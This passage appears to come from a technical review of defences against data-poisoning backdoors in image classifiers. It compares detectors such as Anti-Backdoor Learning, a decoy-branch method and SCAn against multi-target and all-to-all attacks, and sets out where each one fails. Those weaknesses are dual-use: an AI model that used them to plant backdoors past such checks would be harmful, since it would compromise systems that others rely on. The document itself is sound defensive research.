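| SCALE-UP | 68.3% ± 7.4 | 37.9% ± 3.2 | 70.6% ± 9.9 | 57.4% ± 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 50.4% ± 24.1 | 23.1% ± 11.5 | 55.6% ± 18.8 | 44.6% ± 18.4 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 3.6% ± 0.6 | 2.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 5.0 | 44.1% ± 6.4 |

A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a defence worked. Without any defence, the ten-target attack succeeded only 43.8% of the time at a 0.2% poisoning rate, and Neural Cleanse barely changed that. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the undefended attack succeeded 81.7% of the time with two targets and 75.9% with ten. Against those baselines, IBD-PSC removed most of the two-target backdoor at 0.6% and little of the ten-target one. SCALE-UP tests for nearly the same property by amplifying the image's pixel values but, unlike IBD-PSC, did worse with two targets than with ten.

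Li and colleagues designed Anti-Backdoor Learning to isolate the images whose loss falls fastest early in training and then unlearn them. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, it cut attack success to below 4% whether there were two, five, eight or ten targets. This was the most surprising result, because the early drop in loss on poisoned images stands out less as the number of targets grows, so the method should do badly against several targets. It was less effective at higher poisoning rates: with ten targets, attack success was 10.3% at a rate of 0.4% and 44.1% at 0.6%.

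The method may have found the poisoned images despite the weaker loss signal, or a backdoor learned from about ten images per label may be easy to erase. The second explanation can't fully account for the result, because the same ten-target attack still succeeded 23.1% of the time after fine-pruning. Counting the poisoned images among those the method isolated would show whether the signal was there. General damage to the network could also explain the result. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 dataset from 91.2% to 70.4%. Wang and colleagues reduced its learning rate to limit such damage, but their comparison reports only attack success.

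The decoy defence, published in August 2026, also relies on networks learning backdoors quickly. It adds a shallow side branch meant to absorb the backdoor during training, then discards the branch. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%. All ten attacks had a single target label, and the paper reports no test on an all-to-all or source-specific payload.

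The same design may not work for an all-to-all backdoor. During training, the side branch gradually came to give every image the target label, so it couldn't represent a rule with ten labels. A larger branch might, but in the paper's tests, the main network still learned WaNet's warp backdoor when the side branch was slightly larger. The backdoor then succeeded 80.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the standard-size branch.

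### A test that uses all the classes

Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, finds source-specific backdoors that the others miss. Like activation clustering, it looks for two groups of images within one label, but it first uses the other classes to learn what ordinary variation looks like. It treats each representation as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

Here μ is a vector for the class and ε is variation from factors like lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that ε has the same distribution in every class and estimates its covariance from a small set of clean images. For each label, it then tests whether two values of μ fit that label's images much better than one, and flags labels whose test statistic is far above the rest.

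SCAn measures distances relative to ordinary variation. In the earlier example of overlapping plots, it would count the hidden 4-unit gap between the two groups as 8 standard deviations, but a 4-unit gap along the lighting direction as only 1.3.

With the threshold set to catch 95% of source-specific backdoors, SCAn raised false alarms on 0.15% of road-sign labels and on no CIFAR-10 labels. Activation clustering, which also examines representations of the training images, had false-alarm rates of 77.5% on road signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. The source-specific payload therefore weakened the signal that activation clustering uses, but triggered images still differed from normal ones.

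SCAn can fail even when an attack has only one target. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on 14 one-target attacks on CIFAR-10, it detected every poisoned image in five of them and none in the other nine, which included a blended pattern and WaNet's warp. The kind of trigger can evidently affect SCAn's detection as much as the payload does.

All-to-all backdoors are harder for SCAn because every label receives poisoned images, leaving no clean label for comparison. Tang and colleagues did not try SCAn on a single trigger with permuted labels. Their closest test used several triggers, each with its own target. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected road-sign classes at eight triggers. With 18%, it could handle 21 targets among the 43 classes. An all-to-all backdoor would still mix two groups of images under each label, so SCAn's test within each class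 might detect it even if the comparison between classes failed.
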